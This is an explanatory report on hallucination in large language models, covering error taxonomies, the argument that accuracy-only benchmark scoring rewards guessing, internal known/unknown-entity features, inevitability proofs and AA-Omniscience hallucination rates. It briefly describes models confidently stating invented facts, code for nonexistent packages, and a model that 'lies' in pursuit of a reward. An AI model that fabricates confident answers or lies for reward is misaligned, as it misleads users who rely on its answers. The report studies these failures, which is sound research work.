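# Hallucination in large language models: its types, its measured rates, and what averaging many answers does to it

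## What counts as a hallucination

A large language model writes text piece by piece, predicting at each step what should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Much of what they write is true, but they also state false things in the same assured tone, and researchers call this hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for the birthday of the lead author, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

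The three dates differ because a language model has no "birthday" field to look up. A database with a wrong date in that field would return the same wrong date every time.

### How one question gets several answers

A large language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. A sampling routine then draws one token at random, in proportion to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. These steps repeat until the answer is complete. Each complete answer is a sample. If someone asks the same question again, the draws can differ, and because each token affects the probabilities of all later ones, a different first token can lead to a completely different answer.

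Many systems let the operator adjust how random the draws are through a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the routine raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a model gives "03" a 60% chance of opening the date, "15" a 30% chance and "01" a 10% chance. A temperature of 1 leaves these figures unchanged, a temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to about 78%, 20% and 2%, and a temperature of 2 flattens them to about 47%, 33% and 19%. At a temperature of zero, the routine always takes the most likely token, so the date always opens with "03". This hides the other candidates but gives the model no better information about the birthday, so a consistent answer may still be unreliable.

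### The main classifications

Researchers classify hallucinations in several ways, each for a different purpose. The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations comes from work on automatic summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to compare one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles with the articles. They counted any part of a summary as hallucinated if the article did not support it. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material in the article, while an extrinsic one adds material that the article does not contain.

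One of the articles reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and named Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival. One system's summary called Khan a former mayor, which is an intrinsic hallucination. Another system wrote "Nigel Goldsmith", where "Nigel" is extrinsic. A third added that the election was in 2016, which is also extrinsic because the article never gave the year. That year is correct, but over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in the study were wrong.

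The split helps people who build systems that work from documents guess where an error came from. Maynez and colleagues suspected that intrinsic errors come from a poor internal representation of the document, and extrinsic ones from a text generator that ignores it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) applied both terms to dialogue, translation and other tasks, with slightly different definitions. In that survey, intrinsic output contradicts the source, and extrinsic output can't be verified from it. Kalai and colleagues use "extrinsic" for output that contradicts the training data or external reality, so the word may not mean the same thing in a recent paper as it did in 2020.

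A closed-book question is one the model must answer from memory, without documents or search. In a grounded task, the answer must rest on documents. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) designed the classification in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* to cover both. Factuality hallucinations conflict with verifiable facts about the world or cannot be verified at all. Huang and colleagues give the examples of an answer that credits Thomas Edison with the telephone and one that blames the building of the Eiffel Tower for the extinction of the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from what the user supplied or from the model's own earlier steps. A checker can use this distinction to decide whether to look for errors by comparing the answer with the world or with the conversation.

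Huang and colleagues define the faithfulness class broadly enough to include failures to follow instructions. In one example, a model asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish replies that the capital of France is Paris. The answer is true, and most people would hesitate to call it a hallucination.

Neither of these classifications considers whether the answer changes when the question is repeated. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use the term confabulations for errors that are also arbitrary, meaning that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D, under the same instructions. In another test, they asked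 a model what the protein STARD10 does. Successive answers described it as regulating the cell's skeleton, then the recombination of chromosomes, then the breakdown of fats in the liver, and all were equally fluent.

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulations from errors that a model makes consistently because its training data contained a common misconception. They also exclude systematic failures of reasoning and cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward. Their method, semantic entropy, detects confabulations by sampling answers to the same question repeatedly and measuring how much the answers vary in meaning. This kind of check misses stable errors, which are false answers that recur in most samples.

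An example from Ji and colleagues illustrates all three classifications. A text reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary of it puts the approval in 2021. The hallucination is intrinsic because the summary contradicts its source. It is a failure of faithfulness and, since the text has the year right, also of factuality. Checking whether it is a confabulation requires running the system again, say twenty times. The error is arbitrary, and therefore a confabulation, if the year keeps changing, and stable if it is 2021 nearly every time.

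Now suppose the summary had given the date as December 2019. The month is correct but does not appear in the text, so the addition is extrinsic and unfaithful, even though it is factual. If someone instead asks the question closed-book, without supplying the text, faithfulness does not apply to a reply of "2021" because there is no source document. A checker can compare the reply only with facts about the world and with other answers from the model.

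### Where false numbers come from

Numbers deserve separate treatment, because people can average them and because a false number looks just like a true one. Sometimes a model invents a number, producing a value of the right form with little or nothing to base it on. The three birthdays look like examples of this. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a regularly updated review of software that pulls data out of medical studies, describes language models that made up participant numbers. It also describes models, tuned on reports of randomised trials, that filled in typical trial details when given a paper about something else.

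Other numbers are misremembered, meaning that the training text left some trace of the fact but the model reproduces it wrongly. Kalai finished his dissertation in 2001. When he and his colleagues asked three chatbots for its title, ChatGPT dated it to 2002 at Carnegie Mellon, DeepSeek to 2005 at Harvard and Llama to 2007 at MIT. The first date looks misremembered and the other two look invented. But a pure guess can also be one year off, so an outsider can't tell for sure from a single answer whether the model misremembered or guessed.

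A model can also misread a number in a document. Ji and colleagues show a results table in which the Houston Rockets have 18 wins and 5 losses, and a generated match report that gives their record as 18-4. This kind of error is the easiest to catch if the table is still available.

Finally, a model can miscalculate. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a model correctly reduced the equation 2x + 3 = 11 to 2x = 8 but then concluded that x = 3. Models also miscount. Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, which has one. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered either 2 or 3, and Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave answers as high as 7.

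The DEEPSEEK answers show that for numbers, the difference between confabulation and stable error is a matter of degree. The value varied between 2 and 3, so in one sense it was arbitrary, but it was too high in all ten trials. Someone who looked only at how much a number varies between samples would miss that its error is always in the same direction.

A rough estimate that is labelled as one is not a hallucination, however far off it proves to be. A reader who sees "Perhaps 300 people, but this is a guess" knows to check the figure, while a reader who sees "312 people" gets no such warning. Kalai and colleagues draw the same contrast between "Sometime in autumn" and "September 30" as answers to a question about a date. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as a confident incorrect response, and counts a response as confident unless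 it explicitly expresses uncertainty. The label stops helping if a program extracts the 300 and drops the rest of the sentence, because readers can then no longer see that the figure was a guess.

### The dispute over the word

Ji and colleagues trace the term "hallucination" to computer vision, where it was first used favourably for software adding plausible detail to sharpen or complete a picture. In psychology, a hallucination is something a waking person perceives without any outside stimulus. Critics object that a language model perceives nothing and that the metaphor makes a program sound like a mind. Farquhar and colleagues accept that such metaphors need care, but they keep the term, arguing that people adopted it so widely because it points to something important.

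The best-known alternative to "hallucination" is "confabulation". Clinicians use it for patients who fill a gap in memory with a false account and don't intend to deceive, which seems a closer fit. But researchers now use it in two nearly opposite senses, even though Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers that use them. Farquhar and colleagues use it only for answers that change arbitrarily, while Kim and colleagues use it only for errors that persist in every variation they try. Kim's team takes a question that a model got wrong and asks it again in 30 paraphrases, with varied instructions and temperatures. If any variant produces the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion, after the trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. (People answer "two", though they know it was Noah.) If every variant fails and the model never expresses doubt, they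 call the error a confabulation. That label is always provisional, because one more paraphrase might still produce the right answer.

By this test, the sotorasib error counts as a semantic illusion, since the right answer turns up some of the time. A misconception that a model repeats under every phrasing counts as a confabulation, though Farquhar and colleagues meant to exclude such errors from that term. Their definition depends on whether the samples scatter, whereas this test depends on whether any of them is correct. Both properties matter when combining samples into one answer, but this report uses "confabulation" only in Farquhar and colleagues' sense.

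Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, would replace the medical vocabulary with "bullshit", a term they take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. For Frankfurt, a liar misrepresents the facts, whereas a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to and may well say true things. They argue that language models are in an important way indifferent to the truth of their outputs. They distinguish two senses in which a model could be a bullshitter and hold that models clearly meet at least one. Their argument does not require that a chatbot intend to mislead, and their published *Correction* (2024) restates that they are not confident chatbots have any intentions at all.

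"Indifferent" may be too strong. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal activity helps predict whether its statements are accurate, so the system contains some information about truth. Hicks and colleagues could reply that their charge concerns aims, and that a system can contain such information without aiming at truth. A more practical problem is that their term applies to correct answers as well as wrong ones. It may be a good description of what a language model does overall, but it can't be used to count errors.

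Researchers who keep the word "hallucination" still disagree about what it covers. Kees van Deemter argued in 2024 that the existing definitions are flawed, and later work suggests that they have not improved much. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers from major conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors, of whom 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty and four reported doing so in their own work.

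Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, objects to a simple yes-or-no label because errors differ in how much they matter. If a summary of a medical consultation falsely states that the patient was vomiting, the mistake could change the treatment. The same mistake about the patient's wife probably would not. Numerical errors also vary in size, since a dissertation date can be wrong by one year or by six. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, propose treating every hallucination as an inaccurate model of some "world" that shows in the output. They want each evaluation to name the world it judges against, such as a knowledge base or a source text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, avoid having to settle the definition by reasoning about an abstract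 set of errors. That is enough for proving theorems, but anyone who grades real answers has to decide what goes into the set.

From here on, a hallucination means model output that is presented as fact but is false or unsupported by the source it should rest on. Liu and colleagues ask for a stated reference, which here is the world for a closed-book question and the documents for a grounded task. A correct but unsupported "December 2019" therefore counts when the task is to summarise a text, because a reader who has only the text cannot tell it from a wrong date. The words "presented as fact" follow Kim and colleagues and exclude flagged estimates and abstentions such as "I don't know". The definition includes both errors that vary from answer to answer and errors that repeat. Averaging affects these two kinds very differently, and only repeated sampling can show which kind a given question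 produces.

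## Why language models state false specifics

In *Nature* in April 2026, Kalai and colleagues proposed an explanation for false answers like DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. They then train it further to act as an assistant and try to remove false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces false specifics even if every sentence in the training text is true, and that the usual way of scoring models then gives developers a reason to leave the guesses in.

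### Recognising true text and producing it

Kalai and colleagues start their argument about pretraining with the simpler task of deciding whether a given statement is valid. They prove that a calibrated model that would do badly at this task must also write many false statements.

To set up the task, take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. The training text contains only valid ones. Then build a test in which half the items come from the training text and the other half are errors picked evenly at random. A language model can take this test because it assigns a probability to every text. Label a text "valid" if the model's probability for it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and "error" otherwise. The misclassification rate is the share of labels that are wrong, and the generative error rate is the share of false texts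 in what the model writes. The main theorem connects them:

generative error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 comes from the wrong labels on each side of the cut-off. Above it, the wrong labels belong to errors that the model writes with a probability of more than 1/|E|. The |E| possible errors share half of the test equally, so each makes up only 1/(2|E|) of it. Each error above the cut-off therefore takes up at least twice as much of the model's output as of the test.

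Below the cut-off, the mislabelled texts are valid ones to which the model assigns too little probability. Suppose these texts make up 40% of the training text, and so 20% of the test. If the model is calibrated, about 40% of its own output also falls below the cut-off. Very little of that output can be valid, since there are at most |V| valid texts and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. So nearly 40% of the model's total output must be errors.

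The term |V|/|E| accounts for the few valid texts below the cut-off that the model writes. It is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones. A question about a birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The term δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the training text above the cut-off and the share of the model's output above it.

The bound can be very tight, as in the case of a single birthday. Suppose a model has learned nothing about the date and gives each of the 365 days the same probability. Since 1/365 is just below the cut-off of 1/364, the labelling rule marks every date as an error. It labels the false dates correctly and the true date incorrectly. The true date makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. No date has a probability above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%,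 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as a valid answer, so a model that gives it to every question never writes anything false. This is consistent with the theorem. If the training text always gives the date, all of the model's output lies above the cut-off and none of the training text does, so δ is 1 and the bound is below zero.

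The argument therefore depends on pretraining keeping δ small. One can multiply the probabilities of all texts above the cut-off by a common factor, then rescale all probabilities to sum to one. If δ is not zero, some factor slightly above or below one would improve the model's predictions of its training text, so training could have gone further. Any model flexible enough to make this adjustment should end up with a small δ. Calibration generally means that confidence matches how often answers are right. For example, it should rain on 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Full calibration requires this match at every level of confidence, but δ measures it at only one cut-off, so a small δ is a weak form of calibration.

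By contrast, Kalai and colleagues expect a finished assistant that does not hallucinate to be poorly calibrated in this sense, because it has to depart from the patterns of its training text whenever it lacks the fact. Its stated confidence can still be accurate.

### Facts that appear only once

Some validity tasks are much harder than others. Spelling follows consistent patterns, so pretrained models rarely misspell words. Counting letters also follows a rule, but the rule is hard for a model to apply because it receives text as tokens rather than letters. Birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with pet photographs, which an algorithm can learn to label "cat" or "dog" but not with each pet's birthday.

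For arbitrary facts like these, a statistical method called the Good-Turing estimate approximates the error. Suppose a body of text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. A mention picked at random has a 20% chance of concerning someone the other 999 do not cover. The chance is almost the same for a new mention from the same source, so about 20% of further birthday questions should concern people whose birthdays the text never gave. Kalai and colleagues call the share of one-off facts, here 20%, the singleton rate.

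A model cannot infer the birthdays missing from its training text from the other birthdays in it. Kalai and colleagues' proof, in their supplement, notes that the missing dates could just as well be drawn at random after training, so no learning method can beat chance on them. A calibrated model still gives a date about as often as its training text does, so it should give false dates for at least about 20% of birthday questions. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the problem, because the model still has to match how often that text gives a date.

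The singletons only serve to estimate how much the text left out. The claim is not that models get these one-off facts wrong, and a model may have memorised all 200 of those dates. The supplement describes an algorithm that memorises every date it sees, guesses evenly among the rest and stays perfectly calibrated. Apart from sampling error, its error rate is just below the singleton rate, so in this idealised setting the bound is close to the best possible.

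The full bound subtracts three corrections from the singleton rate and holds with a probability of at least 99%. For N training examples it is:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of wrong answers to a question, so for birthdays the first correction is about half a percentage point. The next is about 12 points for a million training examples and 1.5 points for a hundred million. If δ is zero, a singleton rate of 20% therefore guarantees an error rate of at least just under 8% with a million examples and about 18% with a hundred million. The figure of "at least 20%" is an approximation for very large training sets.

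Country capitals, by contrast, have a singleton rate of about zero because training text mentions nearly all of them many times. The lower bound on errors is therefore also about zero, and models do rarely get capitals wrong.

References to books and articles fit this explanation less well. Authors, publishers and libraries repeat titles in many places, so Kalai and colleagues would expect a low singleton rate, yet models are notorious for inventing references. They attribute this to neural networks storing titles less reliably than a database would. They illustrate this kind of failure with trigram models, an old type of predictor that chose each word based on the previous two. Suppose a trigram model has to continue "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". It uses only the words "out of", so it makes the same prediction for both. Since one should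 continue with "her mind" and the other with "his mind", the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

This is plausible, and it does not contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum. But Kalai and colleagues do not measure how well any model represents titles. False references are consistent with the theory, but someone relying on a low singleton rate alone would have expected few of them.

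The two causes also produce different patterns of error when someone repeats a question. A model with no information about a date gives varying guesses, which are confabulations. A poor representation can bias every answer in the same direction, as with the overcounted Ds in DEEPSEEK. The theorem counts both kinds of error the same way.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the earlier form of the singleton bound that Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in 2024. They used 10,000 film records to train simple models that choose each word based on the one before it, and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which lowers the minimum hallucination rate that the theory requires.

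They then trained two older language models, T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. With T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training worsened calibration and cut hallucination by roughly 40%. With GPT-2, hallucination fell by only 8–10%, and only when the repetition came at the start. These results support the predicted trade-off between calibration and false output, but the size of the effect varied considerably between the models, which are far smaller than those behind current chatbots. Kalai and Vempala were also the paper's two reviewers.

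### Why scoring rewards a guess

Developers can teach a model to abstain, so pretraining alone doesn't explain why models state false specifics. The second half of the *Nature* argument concerns why developers don't teach abstention more. Most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. A guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has no chance. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, because at least one possible answer always has some chance of being right, whatever information the model has.

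"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave virtually no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a grading model scores replies to real user requests out of ten. Under its instructions, an abstention would probably still score lower (3 or 4) than a fair answer containing hallucinations (5 or 6).

Scoring of this kind can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but deducting a tenth of a point per error would put GPT-5-mini first.

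The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose begins by deducting points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error loses L points. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − L(1 − p), so answering is better than abstaining only if p exceeds t = L/(1 + L).

With L = 3, the threshold is 75%. An answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 3 × 0.2, or 0.2. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 3 × 0.3, or −0.2, so the model should abstain. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. A penalty of zero is the same as ordinary accuracy scoring, under which any guess is worth making. Awarding t points for abstaining and nothing for an error creates the same incentive.

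Penalizing errors is an old idea in human exams. Kalai and colleagues add the open rubric, in which the penalty is stated in the question. A model can then guess freely when there is no penalty and be more cautious when the penalty is high. When GPT-5-mini was told that only correct answers counted, it almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Only about one in ten of the extra answers was correct, which suggests that it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have answered incorrectly.

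In February 2026 they also tried open rubrics on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than always replying "I don't know". A simple check for agreement between two answers lowered accuracy under ordinary scoring but improved scores under open rubrics, which would give developers a reason to adopt the check.

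Kalai and colleagues also have reservations. Users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a test without one is closer to real use. Such a test could also measure whether a model recognises which errors would do serious harm, a judgement it doesn't have to make when it is shown the scoring rubric. Sorting answers into correct, incorrect and abstaining also leaves no place for hedged replies such as "I would guess…".

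The experiment used finished models, not models retrained under different scoring. It shows that guessing raises scores on most benchmarks, but not how much of the remaining hallucination comes from developers optimising models for benchmark scores. Three of the four authors work or have worked for OpenAI. Like its competitors, OpenAI publishes results on several of the benchmarks the authors criticise.

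### Internal signals for known and unknown names

A model can abstain selectively only if it has an internal signal that distinguishes what it can recall from what it can't. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1. They did this with a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. At each layer, a model represents a token as a long list of numbers, and the autoencoder breaks this list into a small number of active "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable topic or property.

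The team asked Gemma about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. One feature was active for "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another for the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the invented "Turquoise Submarine".

To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers increased or removed them while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Increasing the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost every time, and removing it from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Increasing the "known" feature lowered refusals only slightly overall, though in one case it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. Effects were weaker in the larger models, and the interventions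 were strong, about twice the size of the model's normal internal signal.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, before chat training, and infer that later training used an existing mechanism. This fits the two-stage account well. Pretraining leaves a model with some information about the limits of its recall, and further training can connect that information to refusal.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to "I can't answer" are on by default, and features for familiar people or topics switch them off. The model therefore answers a question about Michael Jordan but declines one about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, it replied that Batkin plays chess.

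The same failure can occur without any intervention. If a model recognises a person's name but has no other information about them, that recognition may suppress its refusal, so it gives a plausible answer instead. This could help explain false references, since a model may recognise a well-known author without reliable information about what that author wrote. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

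Studies from 2026 suggest that refusal is more complicated than a simple switch. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended. It never refused a question about an obscure older fact, although it got about two-thirds of those wrong. Its refusals seemed to depend more on recent dates in the question than on a lack of knowledge.

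Kazei then pushed the model's internal state in the direction of refusal. Most wrong answers now opened like refusals, but only about a third continued as refusals, and the rest went back to giving an answer. Forcing the opening words alone worked equally well. Pushing the internal state the other way turned most refusals into false answers and left correct answers intact. This direction therefore controls how a reply begins but does not hold the knowledge behind it. Kazei also found no specific feature for making things up. This model seems to attempt an answer by default, whereas Anthropic found that Claude declines by default.

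Detecting an unknown entity may not make a model more likely to refuse. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's activations that perfectly separates invented entities from real ones but makes a fabricated answer more likely. When asked for the capital of "Norlandia", the model assigned a probability of about 99% to starting its reply with "Nor", a piece of the invented name.

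*HalluSAE* (2026) links some features to substituted numbers and others to swapped names. If these links hold up, some false numbers have a systematic cause and may recur when someone asks the question again.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Several papers claim to prove that no language model can avoid hallucination. The best known, *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024), defines hallucination as any difference between a model's output and the answer given by a "ground truth" function, which has one correct answer to every possible question.

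The proof by Xu and colleagues uses diagonalisation, a technique Georg Cantor developed to compare infinite sets. They list every model in one column and every question along the top, and fill in the table with the models' answers. They then define the truth so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on, which makes every model wrong at least once. In a stronger version, the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models up to that number in the list, so each model is wrong about infinitely many questions. They add that a group of models working together counts as one model, so the result also applies to combined models.

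The theorem allows the truth to be any computable function, including one that the prover builds specifically to contradict the models. It shows that for any model there is some possible world in which it fails, but it does not explain why models get birthdays wrong in the actual world. Xu and colleagues identify real tasks that are too demanding for existing models, such as listing every string of length n from a two-letter alphabet, because the number of strings doubles with each added letter. They acknowledge that their result does not cover errors on problems that a model has the computational capacity to solve. The theorem also assumes that a model learns only from examples of questions and answers, so it does not apply to a system that can consult a database.

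Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept a version of the theorem but dispute its practical importance. An infinite set of questions can still have a tiny total probability, as with questions longer than a million characters, which hardly anyone asks. They prove that suitable training can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as desired, if the training data are good and plentiful enough and the developer has prior information about input lengths. The proof shows what is possible in principle, but it doesn't establish that real developers have enough data, and they lack it for facts such as birthdays that appear only once in the training data.

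Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can abstain. They accept that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions have no available answer. But a small model that has learned no Māori can reply "I don't know" to a question in Māori, and this may be easier for it than for a model that has learned a little and must judge whether that is enough. They assume that an abstention does not count as an error and that developers can train a model away from the calibration that pretraining produces.

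The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their proof applies only when a model answers something outside its training data. A system that must answer every question from what it has learned will inevitably hallucinate, but if it may decline to answer, its hallucination rate depends on how well it recognises gaps in its information and how many correct answers its developer will give up.

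Current models still recognise those gaps unevenly. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 open-weight models impossible programming requests, such as using a software package that does not exist. The models refused 31% of the time and wrote code with no real basis 54% of the time. They wrongly refused only one of 1,547 solvable requests, so general overcaution does not explain their refusals. Larger models were better at spotting theoretical impossibilities but barely better at spotting invented packages. One with 671 billion parameters wrote code for every nonexistent package requested from two major software libraries, npm and Rust's crates.

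## Error rates when models answer from memory

Researchers measure how often models make up answers by asking them short closed-book questions that each have one correct answer. A model can recall the answer, guess or abstain. A second model compares each reply with a reference answer and usually marks it "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", though some benchmarks add "partially correct". Every published rate is a ratio between counts of these marks, so two rates can differ widely just because the testers divided the same number of wrong answers by different totals.

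### From SimpleQA to AA-Omniscience

OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions, in 2024. One person wrote each question and answer, and a second person had to reach the same answer independently. The writers also looked for questions that OpenAI's models at the time got wrong. A third person answered a sample of 1,000 questions, and OpenAI then estimated that about 3% of the full set was faulty, for example because questions were ambiguous or websites disagreed about the answer. In 2025 Google researchers published a successor, SimpleQA Verified, for which they cut the set to 1,000 questions, removed near-duplicates and doubtful reference answers, balanced the topics and revised the grader's instructions.

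Writing questions by hand is slow, and many of them end up as trivia. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, automated the work. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then filtered them for difficulty, ambiguity and overlap. One draft question was which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases do, so the revised version specifies a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The system discarded a question about the output of the Bingham Canyon copper mine because no rewording made the answer unique.

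Before each question, AA-Omniscience instructs the model to give only the answer, and to say so if it doesn't know, because that is better than being wrong. Most users give no such instruction, so models may well guess more in ordinary use than they do on this test. But the questions are also much harder than most of what people ask, because Jackson and colleagues tried them on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult. Error rates on AA-Omniscience are therefore useful for comparing models, but they don't predict how often a chatbot will be wrong in ordinary use.

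In one question, the model must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain of the exact value" counts as not attempted. A hedged guess can also count as not attempted. In an example from the grader's instructions, the model says it doesn't know who proposed a certain thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the reply gets neither credit nor a penalty. The definition of hallucination used here likewise excludes guesses that the model labels as guesses.

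By autumn 2026 the best models answered many of the original questions correctly. Version 1.1, launched in October 2026, has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company dropped the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public, added new ones, and fixed some that were ambiguous or had errors. The company warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

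### One set of wrong answers, several rates

Someone could truthfully report GPT-5-mini's error rate on SimpleQA as 21%, 57% or 25%, depending on the denominator. Kalai and colleagues reported that it answered 16% of the questions correctly, and that o4-mini answered 21% correctly. The incorrect rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all questions, was 21% for GPT-5-mini and 77% for o4-mini. It measures how many false statements the test produced. As a share of the questions each model attempted, wrong answers came to 57% and 79%, which indicates how far to trust an answer once the model has given one. As a share of all responses that were not correct, they came to 25% and 97%, which is how often the model made something up when it failed to produce the right answer.

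AA-Omniscience uses this last denominator for what it calls the hallucination rate. With *c* correct, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* not attempted, Jackson and colleagues define:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100 and deducts one point for each wrong answer, so in Kalai and colleagues' framework, a guess is worthwhile only when the model is more than 50% confident. Readers can also calculate rates that a leaderboard leaves out. The incorrect rate is accuracy minus net score, and the hallucination rate is the incorrect rate divided by the share of questions not answered correctly.

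Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting, Max, leads the live leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, the highest on the list. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered 79 − 67 = 12% of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of responses that were not correct, which is 12/21, or about 57%. Because the accuracy and net score are rounded to whole numbers, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

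Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates on the same leaderboard, at 4% each. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) puts the rate for Carbon, which Google had not released by mid-November, at 4.2%, the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly. The article also says Carbon hallucinates "4.2% of the time", which is wrong because the rate is a share of only the questions the model did not answer correctly. Those were at most 55% of the total, so Carbon hallucinated on at most 2.3% of all questions.

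The two Gemini models can have an accuracy of at most about 66%, because neither is in the top three by net score. The lowest of those three scores is 64, which a model with a hallucination rate of 4% would exceed if its accuracy were above about 66%. Both Gemini models are therefore at least 13 percentage points less accurate than Claude Fable 5.2.

LFM3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the list, at 8%. *Introducing LFM3* (2026), from its developer, Liquid AI, reports that the model answered 7.07% of the public AA-Omniscience questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 7.07% as well. This means it answered about 6.6% of the questions wrong. It mostly abstained on the other 86% or so, which is why its hallucination rate is low even though it has very little knowledge of what the test covers.

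| Model (effort setting), late 2026 | Accuracy | Incorrect rate (of all questions) | Hallucination rate (of responses not correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 79% | 12% | about 57% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (High) | 77% | 13% | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Medium) | 45–66% | 1–2% | 4% |
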